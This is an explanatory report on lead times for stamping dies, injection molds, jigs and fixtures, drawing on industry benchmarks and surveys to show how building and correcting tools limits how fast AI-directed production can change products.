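# Lead times for dies, molds, jigs and fixtures, and how they limit the speed of AI-directed production

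## What is production tooling, and what counts as its lead time?

Production tooling is the dies, molds, jigs, fixtures and gauges that a factory buys or builds to make one particular product. These tools shape the product's parts, hold them in position and check their size. The machines that use them, such as presses, molding machines and drills, are general-purpose. When the factory changes to a different product, it can usually keep the machines but needs a new set of tools. Chris Vander Park of the Canadian firm Cavalier Tool & Manufacturing told legislators, "We make things that make things" (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *The Impact of U.S. Tariffs on the Tool, Die, Mould and Metallurgical*, 2026).

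Making a toaster can involve all five kinds of tooling. A die is a shaped metal tool that cuts or forms material in a press, and here it cuts and bends flat steel sheet into the toaster's shell. A difficult shape may need several dies in a row. The plastic knob on the lever comes from a mold, whose two halves close around a cavity in the shape of the knob. The molding machine forces molten plastic into the cavity, and the halves part once the plastic has hardened. A jig holds the toaster's internal bracket and guides the drill to the right places for the screw holes. A fixture holds the shell and the base together while a worker drives the screws. An inspector uses a gauge to check that the slot will take a slice of bread. The gauge can be as simple as two metal blocks, one that must fit into the slot and one that must not.

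People in the trade use these words loosely. Jones (1920) noted in *Jig and Fixture Design* that many shops called any work-holding device a jig. Most textbooks still use the book's distinction, that a jig guides the cutting tool while a fixture only holds the work. Aircraft builders ignore this distinction and call their very large assembly fixtures jigs. Die casters, who force molten metal into steel molds, call those molds dies.

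Toolmakers can buy some components of a new tool ready-made. The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Tools, Dies, and Industrial Molds* (2002) describes suppliers that sell standard-sized mold bases and die sets, which are the frames and guide posts around the working surfaces. The toolmaker still has to cut the surfaces that touch the part, often to within a thousandth of an inch (0.025 mm), and an error there shows up in every part the tool makes.

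### How a drill jig takes over a skill

Suppose the toaster's bracket needs four holes. A worker without a jig reads the drawing, measures from two edges, and scratches crossing lines on the metal. The worker then punches a dent where the lines cross to keep the drill from wandering, clamps the bracket down, and drills. This has to be done for every hole in every bracket, and a slip at any step can leave a hole out of line with its screw.

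A simple drill jig is a steel plate with a clamp, stops for the bracket to rest against, and four hardened sleeves called bushings. The worker pushes the bracket against the stops, tightens the clamp and lowers the drill through each bushing in turn. The toolmaker measured the hole positions once, when placing the bushings, so the worker can drill the holes in the same places on every bracket without measuring.

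This is why Jones could promise parts that were all alike "even with the employment of unskilled labor". Some of the book's advice is plainly about novices. Shops that hired many low-paid workers kept finding pieces upside down in their jigs, which wasted all the earlier work on them, so a good jig is shaped so that the part fits only the right way round. Its clamps stay attached because operators lose loose ones.

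A drill jig moves the skill of positioning the hole from the machine operator to the toolmaker, who typically learned it in an apprenticeship of four or five years. Software can also take over this skill. A computer-controlled machine positions the drill without a jig, though it still needs a fixture to hold the bracket. But in a workshop with ordinary drill presses and inexperienced people, the job can't be done at any speed without a jig, because even with instructions on where to measure, the position of the hole depends on the novice's hands.

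Redesigning work for novices therefore often begins with ordering a tool, and one change can require more than one. The bracket's holes have to line up with holes in the part it screws to, so, as Jones pointed out, a jig for one part almost always requires a matching jig for the other, unless the same jig can serve both. Jones also advised comparing the operation's present cost with its expected cost using the jig, including the cost of the jig itself, and warned that an elaborate jig for a part made only a few times loses money.

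An AI can quickly write new instructions for human workers, but if a redesigned job needs new tools, the workers cannot start it until those tools exist and make good parts. The time this takes then limits the speed of AI-directed labor.

### Hard and soft tooling

Hard tooling is durable tooling for long production runs, usually made of steel or iron. Soft tooling, often made of aluminum or resin, is cheaper and quicker to make but doesn't last as long. Protolabs (2026), a manufacturer that sells both aluminum and steel molds, says aluminum molds last for thousands to tens of thousands of molding cycles, with some making more than 100,000 parts, while steel molds last for hundreds of thousands to millions of cycles. It says companies commonly launch a product with aluminum tooling, then order steel tooling once the design is final and demand is proven.

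Suppliers define "soft" and "hard" tooling differently. SEACOMP's *soft vs hard tooling* (2015) applies "soft" to molds of pre-hardened steel, good for 500,000 shots (a shot is one molding cycle), and "hard" to molds rated for a million. Xometry's *soft tooling vs hard tooling* counts aluminum as hard, though Protolabs calls it soft, and reserves "soft" for materials such as silicone. A lead time for "soft tooling" therefore means little unless the reader also knows the tool's material and how many parts it has to make.

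The tool's material affects its lead time. SEACOMP attributes the longer lead time of its hard tools to tighter tolerances and heat treatment, which hardens the steel by heating and cooling it. Pre-hardened steel has already gone through this step when the toolmaker buys it.

### From a released design to the start of production

A tooling job properly begins when the product's designers release the part design, declaring it fit to build from. The toolmaker then designs the tool, which for a mold includes simulating how the plastic will flow into the cavity. For any tool, the customer usually reviews and approves the design as part of this stage.

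The toolmaker then builds the tool. The U.S. International Trade Commission, whose staff visited toolmakers in the United States, Taiwan, Japan and China, listed the usual steps. The toolmaker programs the cutting machines and orders the steel or a casting, then rough-cuts the metal, treats it to relieve stresses, and makes finer cuts. Workers then assemble the tool and finish its surfaces by hand.

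A finished tool seldom makes a good part at the first attempt, so tryout follows. The Center for Automotive Research's *A Collaborative Business Model for the Tool and Die Industry* (2002) defines tryout as a trial-and-error process of making a part, checking it against its specifications, changing the die and making another part. Each round is a correction loop. The number of loops is hard to predict, because a change that corrects one dimension can throw off another. Hammett, Geddes and colleagues, who studied die rework with Ford, General Motors and two toolmakers, gave this as a main reason why car-body parts of medium or high complexity often go through too many loops. A die commonly goes through two tryouts, one on the toolmaker's press and one on the customer's production press.

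Approval follows tryout and is the formal demonstration that the tool, process and plant can make conforming parts at the required rate. Start of production is the date when the first saleable products leave the line.

In practice the stages overlap. Toolmakers trying to save time sometimes order steel and begin rough machining before the customer has approved the final design, according to the U.S. International Trade Commission. An article from I-Connect007, a publisher for the electronics industry, describes how this worked for a plastic enclosure. The tooling supplier could place its order as soon as the size of the part was fixed. It could start cutting once all the features were "steel-safe", meaning that any later correction would remove metal from the mold instead of adding it, and the last details were finished after that. Because a design like that isn't released on a single day,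 a lead time counted from "design release" could start on any of several dates.

### Where the clock starts and stops

Published lead times for similar tools differ widely, partly because sources measure them between different start and end points. The U.S. International Trade Commission defines lead time as the time between receiving an order and completing it for delivery. G.W.P., a supplier that ships from Zhongshan in China, says a die or mold takes 30 to 40 days, counted from the day the customer confirms the tool drawings. That figure excludes the time spent on the drawings and the seven or so working days the company needs afterward to test the tool, make sample parts, write them up and send them.

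An episode of the podcast China Manufacturing Decoded explains why the "about 8 to 12 weeks" usually quoted for injection molds can turn into 14 to 16 or more. The quoted period usually starts only after the toolmaker has reviewed the part design, the buyer has answered questions and agreed to changes, and both sides have settled the tool design. Buyers tend to assume that it starts when they place the order or pay the deposit. These numbers come from practitioners' experience, not a survey, but the explanation fits G.W.P.'s way of counting.

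The stopping point varies at least as much. A toolmaker may count lead time as ending when the tool makes its first part, even if that part is wrong. Another common stopping point is shipment, but the work remaining after that varies by shop. The Center for Automotive Research compared four American die shops with two Japanese ones and found that the Japanese shops left more of the tryout to the customer's plant, where the die runs in its real production press. Their dies may therefore need more correction after shipment. The center's figures run from die design through tryout, so they exclude quotation and approval.

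Contracts can set a stricter end point. A 2005 Boeing purchasing clause ties acceptance of a supplier's special tooling to acceptance of the first article, the first part that the buyer formally inspects. Under a clause like this, a tool that has been delivered but makes bad parts does not count as finished. The Center for Automotive Research described the traditional payment terms for American car dies as 30% at signing, 30% when the customer approved the final design, 30% at shipment and 10% after validation at the customer's plant. A "lead time" could be measured between any two of those four events.

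Lead time also includes waiting for the shop to finish other work. In Casting Source's trade article *8 Factors Affecting Lead Time*, the president of a Georgia foundry says a customer asking about a simple iron part might hear "Friday" today and "10 weeks" three months later, depending on what else the foundry had promised. The part and equipment would be the same. Toolmakers have queues too, so their quotes also depend partly on how busy they are.

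Moldmakers also have a commercial reason to advertise the shortest lead time they can honestly defend. They compete mainly on price and delivery, according to a 2000 study by the consultancy CIMdata that the U.S. International Trade Commission cites.

In this report, "tool lead time" without a qualifier means the time from the release of the part design to the first acceptable part from the tool, because that interval is the most useful for comparing tools. Many sources measure a different interval, so their figures need a label that identifies it.

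### One mold, three lead times

The following schedule is invented. A company orders a steel mold for the plastic base of its toaster.

| Week | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company asks a toolmaker for a quotation |
| 3 | The company places the order and releases the part design |
| 6 | The company confirms the tool design |
| 14 | The mold produces its first part, which is slightly warped |
| 17 | After two correction loops, the mold produces its first acceptable part |
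| 20 | The company approves the tool, the process and the plant |
| 22 | Saleable toasters begin to leave the line |

Three people give different lead times for the same mold, and all three are correct. The toolmaker counts 8 weeks, from the confirmed tool design to the first part (week 6 to week 14). The company's engineer counts 14 weeks, from the released part design to the first acceptable part (week 3 to week 17), which is the tool lead time as defined above. The launch manager counts 22 weeks, from the first inquiry to the start of production.

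If, on the day of the inquiry, the manager had taken the toolmaker's "8 weeks" as the total lead time and promised toasters for week 8, the promise would have been 14 weeks too early. In week 8, the toolmaker would have been only two weeks into the build. If the toolmaker halved its 8 weeks to 4 and every other step took as long as before, its own lead time would fall by 50%, but the total would fall by only about 18%, from 22 weeks to 18.

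## How long does a stamping die take?

The toaster's shell may need only a few small dies. A car-body panel usually needs four or five large ones, each doing part of the work as the sheet moves from press to press, and building the set takes months. In a 2002 benchmark by the Center for Automotive Research, two Japanese shops averaged about 20 weeks and four American shops about 34. *2026 年半年度报告* (2026), the half-year report of the Chinese die maker Rayhoo Motor Dies, gives 12 to 18 months from order to final delivery, but the company's orders cover far more than the dies for one panel.

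### From forming plan to tryout

The cowl is the panel that runs across a car below the windshield. *Integrating 3D Non-Contact Measurement in the Die Tryout Business Process* (Hammett, Geddes and Guzman, 2008) follows the tryout of a set of four dies for an inner cowl panel. The draw die pulls a flat sheet, or blank, about 1.6 m long and 0.65 m wide, into most of its final shape. Two more dies trim the edges and punch the holes, and the last one bends the flanges, the narrow edges where the cowl joins other parts.

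Work on a set like this starts with a forming plan, in which an engineer decides how many dies the part needs, what each one will do and in what order. Software then simulates the pressing to predict where the sheet will wrinkle or split. Changes are cheap at this stage because nobody has cut any metal yet. Simulation is now routine at large die makers. Tianjin Motor Dies, which describes itself as the world's largest maker of car-panel dies, simulates every part, according to its annual report, *2024 年年度报告* (2025).

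The die designer then draws the tool, including its working surfaces and the heavy body that carries them. Some dies need inserts, separate pieces of steel that punch a hole or harden a small area. Some also need cams, sliding mechanisms that turn the press's downward stroke into a sideways one. Each insert and cam adds work later because someone has to fit it.

To make the body of the die, a pattern maker first cuts a full-size copy of it from plastic foam. A foundry then packs sand around the foam and pours in molten iron, which burns the foam away and takes its place. Each foam pattern makes only one casting, so if the casting is badly flawed, the shop needs a new pattern as well as a new casting.

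Computer-controlled machines then cut the casting to shape. Hammett and colleagues found that most of a machined die's surface lies within 0.05 mm of the computer model, and nearly all of it within 0.1 mm. Inaccurate cutting is rarely the reason a new die makes a part that is 1 or 2 mm off.

Next, workers bolt in the inserts, cams and guides, and fit the two halves of the die to each other by hand. The closed halves should leave an even gap that suits the thickness of the sheet, but large dies and presses flex under load, so surfaces that match in the computer may not match in the press. Workers find the high spots by coating a surface with colored paste, closing the die on a sheet and looking at where the color has transferred. They grind those spots down and try again, a process called spotting. Tianjin Motor Dies has a research project to predict the gaps from scans of earlier dies and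 correct the surfaces before machining, which would leave less to grind. The project had met its first-stage goals by the end of 2024.

Tryout comes last, with its loops of pressing, measuring and reworking.

A shop can work on several dies of a set at once. If it cuts the second die from the computer model of the part, it doesn't have to wait for the draw die to work properly. But the real drawn panel may differ from the model, and then it fits badly in the second die and spotting takes longer. The shop can instead scan a real drawn panel and cut the second die to fit it, which reduces spotting but means waiting for the draw die. Manufacturers that Hammett and colleagues surveyed disagreed about which was better. One scanned drawn panels as standard practice, while another rarely did because it didn't want to tie the later dies to the completion of the draw die.

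### Springback

If you bend a strip of steel and let go, it partly straightens. This is called springback, and it happens to every panel when the die opens. A die cut to exactly the shape of the part therefore tends to make parts with the wrong shape. If a flange should bend through 90 degrees but relaxes by 3, the die has to bend it through about 93.

For a simple flange, a toolmaker can learn the right allowance from experience. Curved panels are less predictable. Hammett and colleagues report that moving the die surface by 1 mm typically moves the part by 0.5 to 2 mm. If an edge is 1 mm too high and the toolmaker lowers that part of the die by 1 mm, the edge may end up anywhere from 0.5 mm too high to 1 mm too low. Unless it comes out right, the die needs another loop.

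Correcting one area of a die can also spoil the panel's shape elsewhere. Pressing stretches some areas of the panel more than others, and the stretched areas pull on those around them. When the die opens, the panel settles into a shape in which these pulls balance. Reworking one corner of the die changes the stretch there and upsets the balance, so the panel can twist or bow somewhere else. A change to the draw die also slightly alters the shape of the panel that goes into the later dies, so they may need rework too.

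Lead time also depends on the metal being stamped. The Center for Automotive Research noted in 2002 that carmakers were rapidly introducing high-strength steels and aluminum, which often spring back more than mild steel. That shift has continued. Tianjin Motor Dies had already studied steels up to a strength grade of 1,180 megapascals, and in 2024 it completed research on dies for grades of 1,300 and above. Simulation has improved a great deal since 2002, but some of that improvement has been used to handle metals that are harder to stamp.

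### The 2002 benchmark

The Center for Automotive Research's comparison is old and small, but unusual in dividing the lead time into steps. It covers the time from the start of die design to the end of tryout at the die shop.

| Step | Four US shops (average weeks) | Two Japanese shops (average weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Die design | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Patterns and castings | 5.8 | 5.1 |
| Machining and assembly | 16.4 | 6.4 |
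| Tryout | 7.6 | 2.8 |
| Total | 34.4 | 19.5 |

The Japanese steps add up to 19.6 because of rounding. The center describes these figures as the time for "a set of dies" in one sentence and for "a die" in the next. The first reading seems more likely, since shops normally build the dies for a panel together.

Almost all of the 15-week difference came from machining and assembly, where the Japanese shops took 10 weeks less, and from tryout, where they took about 5 weeks less. They were no faster at design, and they saved little time on patterns and castings, which every shop in the comparison bought from outside suppliers.

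The center says assembly was faster mainly because there was less to assemble. The Japanese dies had fewer inserts and cams, and they made simpler parts. The shops also standardized their work. They had the screws, hoses and other standard components for each die packed as a kit before assembly started, so nobody had to stop and look for them.

The center also describes how well-run shops kept their machines cutting. They tested the cutting programs before a die reached the machine and used standard locators to load it quickly. Swapping dies on a machine took between half an hour and 4 hours on average in American shops, and between 18 minutes and an hour in the best-organized ones. One Japanese shop ran its machines for fine, three-dimensional milling 87.9% of the time over a year. The center estimated 60% to 85% for American shops, but most did not formally measure this, and some counted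 setup as running time.

The simpler parts saved time again in tryout because they needed less correction. Japanese carmakers also made fewer late design changes. They judged a panel partly by whether it fitted into a good car body, even if some of its dimensions were off, which avoided rounds of correction that would not have improved the car.

The tryout figures probably exaggerate the Japanese lead, though, because they leave out the work that the Japanese shops passed on to the carmaker's plant. The center argued that the plant could be the better place for this work, since people there can see how the die behaves in its production press and how the panel fits the parts around it. But the work still has to be finished before the carmaker gets good panels.

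An American carmaker would not necessarily have saved 15 weeks by ordering dies from Japan. The Japanese shops had spent years fitting their methods to their customers' designs and die standards. The center doubted that they could match their usual prices on an American design, and they may not have matched their usual speed either.

Better organization also seemed to help outside Japan. The center cites a study of about 50 tool and die shops in Europe and South America, in which the best performers had lead times 25% shorter on average. Those shops did more planning and engineering before a job reached the shop floor. They also programmed their machines centrally, so machines didn't stand idle while an operator wrote a program. These are correlations, and a shop with steady, profitable work may find it easier to plan.

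In interviews the same year, industry officials told U.S. International Trade Commission staff that American toolmakers had nine months or less to complete a contract for a carmaker, down from as much as one to two years in about 1997. Nine months is 39 weeks, not far from the benchmark's 34. However, the commission's figure covers molds as well as dies, and it is the time customers allowed, which a toolmaker could overrun. For household appliances, the time allowed had fallen from as long as 30 weeks to as little as 16.

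Design changes made these deadlines harder to meet. According to the commission, changes the customer ordered during the work could add as much as 15 to 20% to the time allotted, or roughly six to eight weeks on a nine-month contract. American carmakers changed their designs more often than Japanese carmakers did, partly because they relied more on styling to sell cars. These changes were a particular problem for dies made in Asia, because they often came after the die had left for the United States, where another shop then had to rework it.

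Toolmakers also finished sooner by working longer hours. The commission reported that toolmakers in Korea and Taiwan ran around the clock, and that shifts of 12 to 14 hours were common for designers as well as production workers.

### How many correction loops?

The benchmark gives the number of weeks that tryout took, but not the number of loops. Hammett and colleagues reported both in a 2007 study. For car-body parts of medium or high complexity, North American shops typically needed five to nine loops over nine to 14 weeks, which works out to a little under two weeks per loop.

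They counted a loop each time the shop reworked one or more dies in the set and then made a new panel for measurement and evaluation. Reworking three dies before pressing the next panel counts as one loop. The count runs from when the shop finishes building the dies to when the customer approves the part at the die shop, so it leaves out any further correction at the carmaker's plant. It may also leave out some early work, because shops adjust a die until the sheet stops splitting before they check dimensions. The researchers treated those early adjustments either as part of building the die or as part of the first loop. They warned that manufacturers define a loop differently, so another company's "five loops" may mean more or less work than theirs.

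The nine to 14 weeks are longer than the 7.6 weeks of tryout in the American half of the 2002 benchmark. The difference doesn't show that tryout got slower, because the loop figures leave out simple parts and the two studies may have measured from different starting points.

The cowl shows how a die can get through tryout with a single loop. The shop cut the draw die to the exact shape of the part, with no allowance for springback. It then pressed a panel and scanned the whole surface with an optical system. The panel was too high in the middle and too low at the ends. Of 265 points on the panel, only 15% were within 0.5 mm of their correct positions, and 49% were more than 1 mm off.

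The team picked five areas to correct and mostly moved the die surface by the same distance as the error, in the opposite direction. Where the panel was 1 mm too high, they made the die 1 mm lower. The re-cut die was up to 2 mm below the part's design shape in the middle and 1.5 mm above it at the ends. On the next panel, 77% of the points were within 0.5 mm and only 5% were more than 1 mm off. The customer approved it because approval did not require every point to be on target.

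One good case doesn't show that most panels could do the same. Hammett and colleagues chose the cowl to demonstrate their method, and it was made from a drawing steel, which is easier to form than the high-strength grades. The simple rule also happened to work. If the part had moved half or twice as far as the die, the team would probably have needed a second loop.

The project's other cases show how much simulation could do at the time. In some, the shop adjusted the die for predicted springback before cutting it, but still had to re-cut it at least once. In others, the shop cut the die to the part's design shape, and the panel passed without major rework because it fitted well in the assembled body. The researchers advised planning for one re-cut on any part of moderate or high complexity.

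Those results are 18 years old. *Virtual Tool Buy-Off* is a more recent but weaker source, an undated article on FormingWorld, a website run by the simulation software vendor AutoForm. Its typical numbers come from informal conversations in the industry. Hoods, body sides and medium-sized reinforcement panels all need at least four loops, and the reinforcement panels commonly need seven or more. Each loop costs about $25,000 for a reinforcement panel, $50,000 for a hood and $125,000 for a body side. If a loop still takes a little under two weeks, four loops take six or seven weeks.

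AutoForm gains if die makers believe that rework is expensive and that better simulation would prevent it, so these numbers may be high, but they are still plausible. The article attributes the rework to new materials and to engineers who don't trust the simulations enough to act on them. Some companies also started relying on simulation late. Another article, FormingWorld's *Smart Die Draw-In Process Established at a Chinese OEM*, describes a carmaker that relied until 2016 on extensive manual adjustment to deal with springback.

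### Lead times in 2025 and 2026

Small stamped parts are usually made with a progressive die. A strip of metal moves through the die one step at a time, and each stroke of the press punches or bends the strip at several stations at once, so a finished part comes off with every stroke. This single die does the whole job and is much smaller than a die for a car panel. Keats' *what are the typical lead times for receiving custom metal stamping parts*, an undated page from an American stamping company, gives a seller's quotation of 8 to 24 weeks for tooling. Keats says the time depends on how quickly the customer approves the design, how often the customer changes it, whether the job needs special gauges, and how many other tools are in the shop.

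For car bodies, most current figures are for large orders. An undated article on a mold seller's website, *How to Effectively Shorten the Mold Manufacturing Cycle?*, gives times for all of a car's panel dies together. Design takes 4 to 5 months, and manufacturing takes up to 12, including 5 to 6.5 months for tryout and quality correction. If manufacturing starts only when design is finished, the total can reach 16 to 17 months. These too are a seller's figures, and the article gives no data to support them.

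Tryout and correction take around half of that manufacturing time. In the 2002 benchmark, they took 22% of the total at the American shops and 14% at the Japanese ones. They may take this long partly because a full set of panels has to fit together. A door that is correct on its own may still leave an uneven gap against the body side, and then one of the two needs more work.

Rayhoo's 12 to 18 months is in line with the article's total and comes from a better source, because a listed company is legally responsible for what it tells investors. But the figure covers the company's whole equipment business, which includes gauges, automated welding lines and robot systems as well as dies. A welding line could easily take longer than the dies, so the figure can't be used as the time to make the dies for a single hood or door.

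Rayhoo also described its capacity as fully used. At the end of June 2026 it had equipment orders worth 5.08 billion yuan, or about 21 months of revenue at the rate of the preceding six months, when equipment revenue was 1.42 billion yuan. Some of that work was already under way, but a new customer's order would compete with it for machines and people.

Tianjin Motor Dies says its dies take a long time to produce and to pass acceptance. The company uses a method from Toyota to measure output in "standard sets", each equal to the work of designing, machining and trying out the draw die for an ordinary sedan's inner door panel. In 2024 it sold 4,906 standard sets and held an average of about 5,020 in stock, so by a rough estimate finished dies stay in stock for about a year.

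That year is probably a wait for final acceptance rather than time in a warehouse. Rayhoo counts revenue from its equipment only when the customer gives final acceptance, and says that earnings from a new factory therefore usually appear about a year late. If Tianjin Motor Dies counts sales the same way, many of the dies in its stock may already be in a carmaker's plant, going through further tryout or even making parts, and the first acceptable panel would come well before the year ends.

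Current public figures for the dies of one outer panel or one structural part are hard to find. The 2002 averages of 20 and 34 weeks remain the most detailed guide to the steps, but design software, cutting machines and materials have all changed since then, so a plan for a 2026 job needs a fresh quotation. The figure of 12 to 18 months is current, but it includes other equipment and is too long for a single panel. Several months is a reasonable starting assumption for one set of large dies.

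## How long does an injection mold or die-casting die take?

A steel mold for a small or medium plastic part usually takes about 6 to 12 weeks, less time than a set of large stamping dies takes. A mold for a large car part can take four months. For the largest die-casting dies, which form whole sections of a car's underbody, testing the design alone can take six months to a year. Cutting metal takes only part of this time, because a half-built mold often sits for days between jobs.

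### From part design to first shot

The toaster's plastic base is a shallow tray with a hole in one side for the power cord. Before designing the mold, the toolmaker checks whether a mold can make the part well, a step called manufacturability review. The walls need a slight taper so the part slides out, and a thick wall next to a thin one may leave a dent as it cools. The toolmaker proposes changes, and the customer accepts or rejects them. According to *Injection Molding Lead Time Breakdown*, an undated guide by the Shanghai moldmaker ZetarMold, a three-day review can stretch to ten days if the customer's engineers discuss changes only at weekly meetings.

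Customers also slow the work by sending poor or unfinished part files. In the American Mold Builders Association's *2023 Operational Efficiencies Report*, one member complained that repeated revisions to customers' data prolonged its design work, which went very quickly when the data was clean.

*AIMold* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the order of steps in mold design. The designer first chooses the direction in which the part will leave the mold, then lays out the parting surface, where the two halves meet. Next, the designer adds moving pieces for any feature that would trap the part, such as the cord hole. A steel pin forms this hole from the side and has to pull out before the mold can open. The sliding block that carries this pin is called a slide, and ZetarMold adds roughly a week to the build for each one. The designer must also place the cooling channels, the pins that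 push the part out, and the gate through which the plastic enters.

The shop then buys steel, a mold base and often a hot runner (heated channels that keep the plastic molten on its way to the cavity). Milling machines rough out the two mold halves. If the steel needs hardening, it goes out for heat treatment before the finishing cuts.

A rotating cutter can't make a sharp inside corner or reach the bottom of a deep, narrow slot, so the shop makes these features by spark erosion. It mills a graphite or copper electrode in the shape of the missing detail and brings it close to the steel, and electric sparks wear the steel away to match. Workers then polish the surfaces and fit the halves and slides together tightly enough that molten plastic can't leak into the joints and leave a thin fin on the part. The mold then goes into a press to make its first parts.

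If the part needs a grained or matte surface, the shop usually textures the mold after the dimensions are right, because any later cut would leave a smooth patch in the texture.

### Which steps can overlap?

Some of this order is fixed. The shop must cut the halves before fitting them together, and assemble the mold before molding a part. But it can mill the two halves and make the electrodes at the same time on three separate machines, and programmers can prepare the next cut while the current one is running. Purchased components only have to arrive in time for the step that uses them, which for a hot runner is usually assembly.

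ZetarMold's guide gives a time range for each step, from review to measurement of the first parts. If these are working days and the steps run one after another, they take 21 to 49 days in total, or about four to ten weeks. The guide also gives 15 to 25 business days for building a single-cavity steel mold, so presumably some steps overlap or a simple mold needs less time for each.

### How much of the time is waiting?

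Baker, in *Do Eight Years Matter?*, compares surveys of North American moldmakers that the accounting and consulting firm Plante & Moran ran in 1998 and 2006. In 1998 the average mold spent more than 90% of its time waiting for the next operation. Baker says that without the waiting, a shop could design and build a mold in two weeks.

Those figures imply an average of about 20 weeks in 1998. Baker also reports that lead time had fallen by 25% by 2006, which would make the average about 15 weeks. These are rough estimates because Baker doesn't give either average and "two weeks" is clearly a round number. Baker predicted that the average, including design, approval and acceptance of the tool, would one day fall below eight weeks, so it was presumably still above eight in 2006.

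The 25% drop understates how much faster the shops became, because by Baker's account the molds of 2006 were three times as complex. In *Make Way for Change*, Mengel reports from the firm's 2003 survey that the time to make an equivalent tool had fallen by more than 20% in two years. Several shops in that survey still found that molds spent 90% of the build time waiting for the next process or for an approval.

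Shops have reason to tolerate this, because a milling machine is expensive and the easiest way to keep it busy is to line up several jobs for it. A rush order can jump the line, but then the other molds wait longer. Harbour Results' *2018 Q1 Tooling Barometer* (2018), a survey of 102 shops, most of them moldmakers, found that moldmakers had orders in hand worth 5.3 months of revenue on average. A new customer would not necessarily have waited 5.3 months, since work on some of those orders had probably begun. About 12% of the work moldmakers had won was on hold for reasons outside their control.

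### Shrinkage, warping and spare metal

Plastic shrinks as it cools, so the cavity has to be larger than the part. Suppose the toaster base should be 200 mm long and the toolmaker expects the plastic to shrink by 0.6%. The toolmaker then makes the cavity 201.2 mm long. If the plastic shrinks by 0.5% instead, the base comes out 0.2 mm too long.

Shrinkage is hard to predict exactly because it depends on both the plastic and how the part is molded. *Toward Knowledge-Guided AI for Inverse Design in Manufacturing* (2025) lists injection pressure, packing pressure, resin temperature and cooling conditions among the settings an engineer has to choose, and the two pressures can vary during a single shot. Packing pressure keeps pushing plastic into the cavity as the first plastic shrinks, so raising it generally reduces shrinkage.

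Shrinkage also varies within the part. A thick area stays hot longer than a thin one and keeps shrinking after its surroundings have set. Glass fibers, which manufacturers add for strength, tend to line up with the flow, and the plastic then shrinks less along them than across them. If one side of a flat tray shrinks more than the other, the tray warps, much as a stamped panel twists after the die opens.

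The toolmaker can sometimes correct the part by changing the press settings, which takes hours. Otherwise the shop has to change the mold's steel. Removing a little is simple, because the shop can put the mold back on a machine and cut. To add steel, a worker has to weld on new metal or fit an insert, then machine and polish the area again. Heat from welding can also distort or crack the mold.

Toolmakers therefore leave spare steel where they are unsure of a dimension. For the toaster base, they might cut the cavity to 201.0 mm instead of 201.2 mm. If the plastic shrinks by 0.5%, the part is right. If it shrinks by 0.6%, the part is 0.2 mm too short, and the shop can cut the cavity longer. For the cord hole, the toolmaker starts with a pin that is slightly too thick, since grinding it down makes the hole smaller. Cutting away steel makes room for more plastic, so the first part should have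 slightly too little.

ZetarMold estimates that about 60% of first trials lead to at least one change to the mold, usually only one, and that each change takes three to five working days. In its example, which involved a small industrial part, the shop deepened a cavity by 0.05 mm, polished it again and molded new samples within four working days. That is far less correction than a set of car-body dies usually needs, partly because one mold makes the whole part. But the 60% is a seller's estimate, and large or warped parts probably need more rounds of changes than the part in the example.

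The shop also needs a press big enough to sample the mold. MSI Mold Builders in Iowa used to send its largest molds elsewhere for sampling and bring them back. Its sales manager said in MoldMaking Technology's *2016 Leadtime Leader Awards HM* (2016) that buying a 3,000-ton press was probably one of the biggest contributors to shorter lead times.

### Small, multi-cavity and large molds

A mold with several cavities makes several parts per shot, but each cavity must be cut, polished and measured. ZetarMold estimates in one place that each extra cavity adds three to five days, and in another that it adds five to seven. At those rates, a four-cavity mold takes nine to 21 working days longer than a single-cavity one, though a shop with enough machines could cut the cavities at the same time.

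The figures for larger molds come from two American shops recognized for their lead times, so other shops may be slower. MSI builds mostly one- and two-cavity molds. Maximum Mold Group, described in MoldMaking Technology's *2018 Leadtime Leader Award Winner* (2018), builds both plastic molds and die-casting dies.

| Mold | Shop and year | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, single-cavity, steel | ZetarMold, undated | 3–5 weeks |
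| Four-cavity, steel | Calculated from ZetarMold | 5–9 weeks |
| Small or medium, for presses up to 600 tons | MSI, 2016 | 6–8 weeks |
| Large, for presses up to 2,000 tons | MSI, 2016 | 8–12 weeks |
| "Giant", for presses of 2,000–7,000 tons | MSI, 2016 | 12–16 weeks |
| Small | Maximum Mold, 2018 | 6–8 weeks |
| Large | Maximum Mold, 2018 | 16 weeks |
| Multiple complex molds | Maximum Mold, 2018 | 25–30 weeks |

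A mold for a bumper or an instrument panel would usually be in MSI's large or giant group. ZetarMold's figures cover only the build. The American figures probably run from order to delivery, because the questionnaire for a later round of the same award, Gardner Business Media's *2024 Leadtime Leader Survey* (2024), defines lead time that way.

A wider survey found a similar average, but it also covered other tools. The U.S. International Trade Commission surveyed 252 American makers of tools, dies and molds and found that average lead time fell from 14 weeks in 1999 to 11 in 2001. Individual answers ranged from less than one week to 55 weeks. Of the shops that had become faster, most credited better technology and efficiency, and 15% said they had fewer orders waiting. Shorter queues may have mattered more than that 15% suggests, since the surveyed shops' shipments fell by about 20% between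 2000 and 2001.

Survey averages for 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. The closest substitute is a press release from the Chinese moldmaker First Mold, carried by Mammoth Times (2025). It cites a consultancy, Global Fabrication Metrics, for a 2024 average of 8 to 12 weeks from frozen part design to qualified tool. First Mold was advertising a 25% cut in its own lead time, so it had a reason to quote a high average. *Rapid Injection Molding Accelerates Auto Product Development*, an undated trade article in Industry Today, gives 8 to 10 weeks for conventional molds. Neither source is strong, but both figures fit the American shops' lead times.

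Molds also tend to arrive later than quoted. Tech-Clarity's *Breaking the Mold* (2019), which the software vendor Siemens distributes, surveyed more than 370 moldmakers and found that molds took 28% longer to deliver than the shops had expected when they bid. At that rate, a mold quoted at eight weeks would take just over ten. Part defects such as warping could lengthen the mold trial by 42%.

### A 14-week schedule for a medium mold

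The toaster-base mold in the first section took 14 weeks from release of the part design to the first acceptable part. The schedule below shows how those weeks might be spent on a single-cavity steel mold with one slide and a hot runner. All durations are assumed. The last column gives ZetarMold's range in working days for comparison.

| Weeks | Work | Assumed time | ZetarMold's range |
|---|---|---|---|
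| 1–3 | Manufacturability review, mold design, customer's approval | 15 days | 3–7 days |
| 4–5 | Delivery of steel and mold base, programming | 10 days | 3–10 days |
| 6–8 | Milling, with electrodes made on another machine | 15 days | 7–15 days |
| 9 | Spark erosion and wire cutting | 5 days | 3–7 days |
| 10 | Polishing, fitting, installation of the hot runner | 5 days | 3–5 days |
| 11 | First shots and measurement | 5 days | 2–5 days |
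| 12–14 | Two correction loops | 15 days | 6–10 days |

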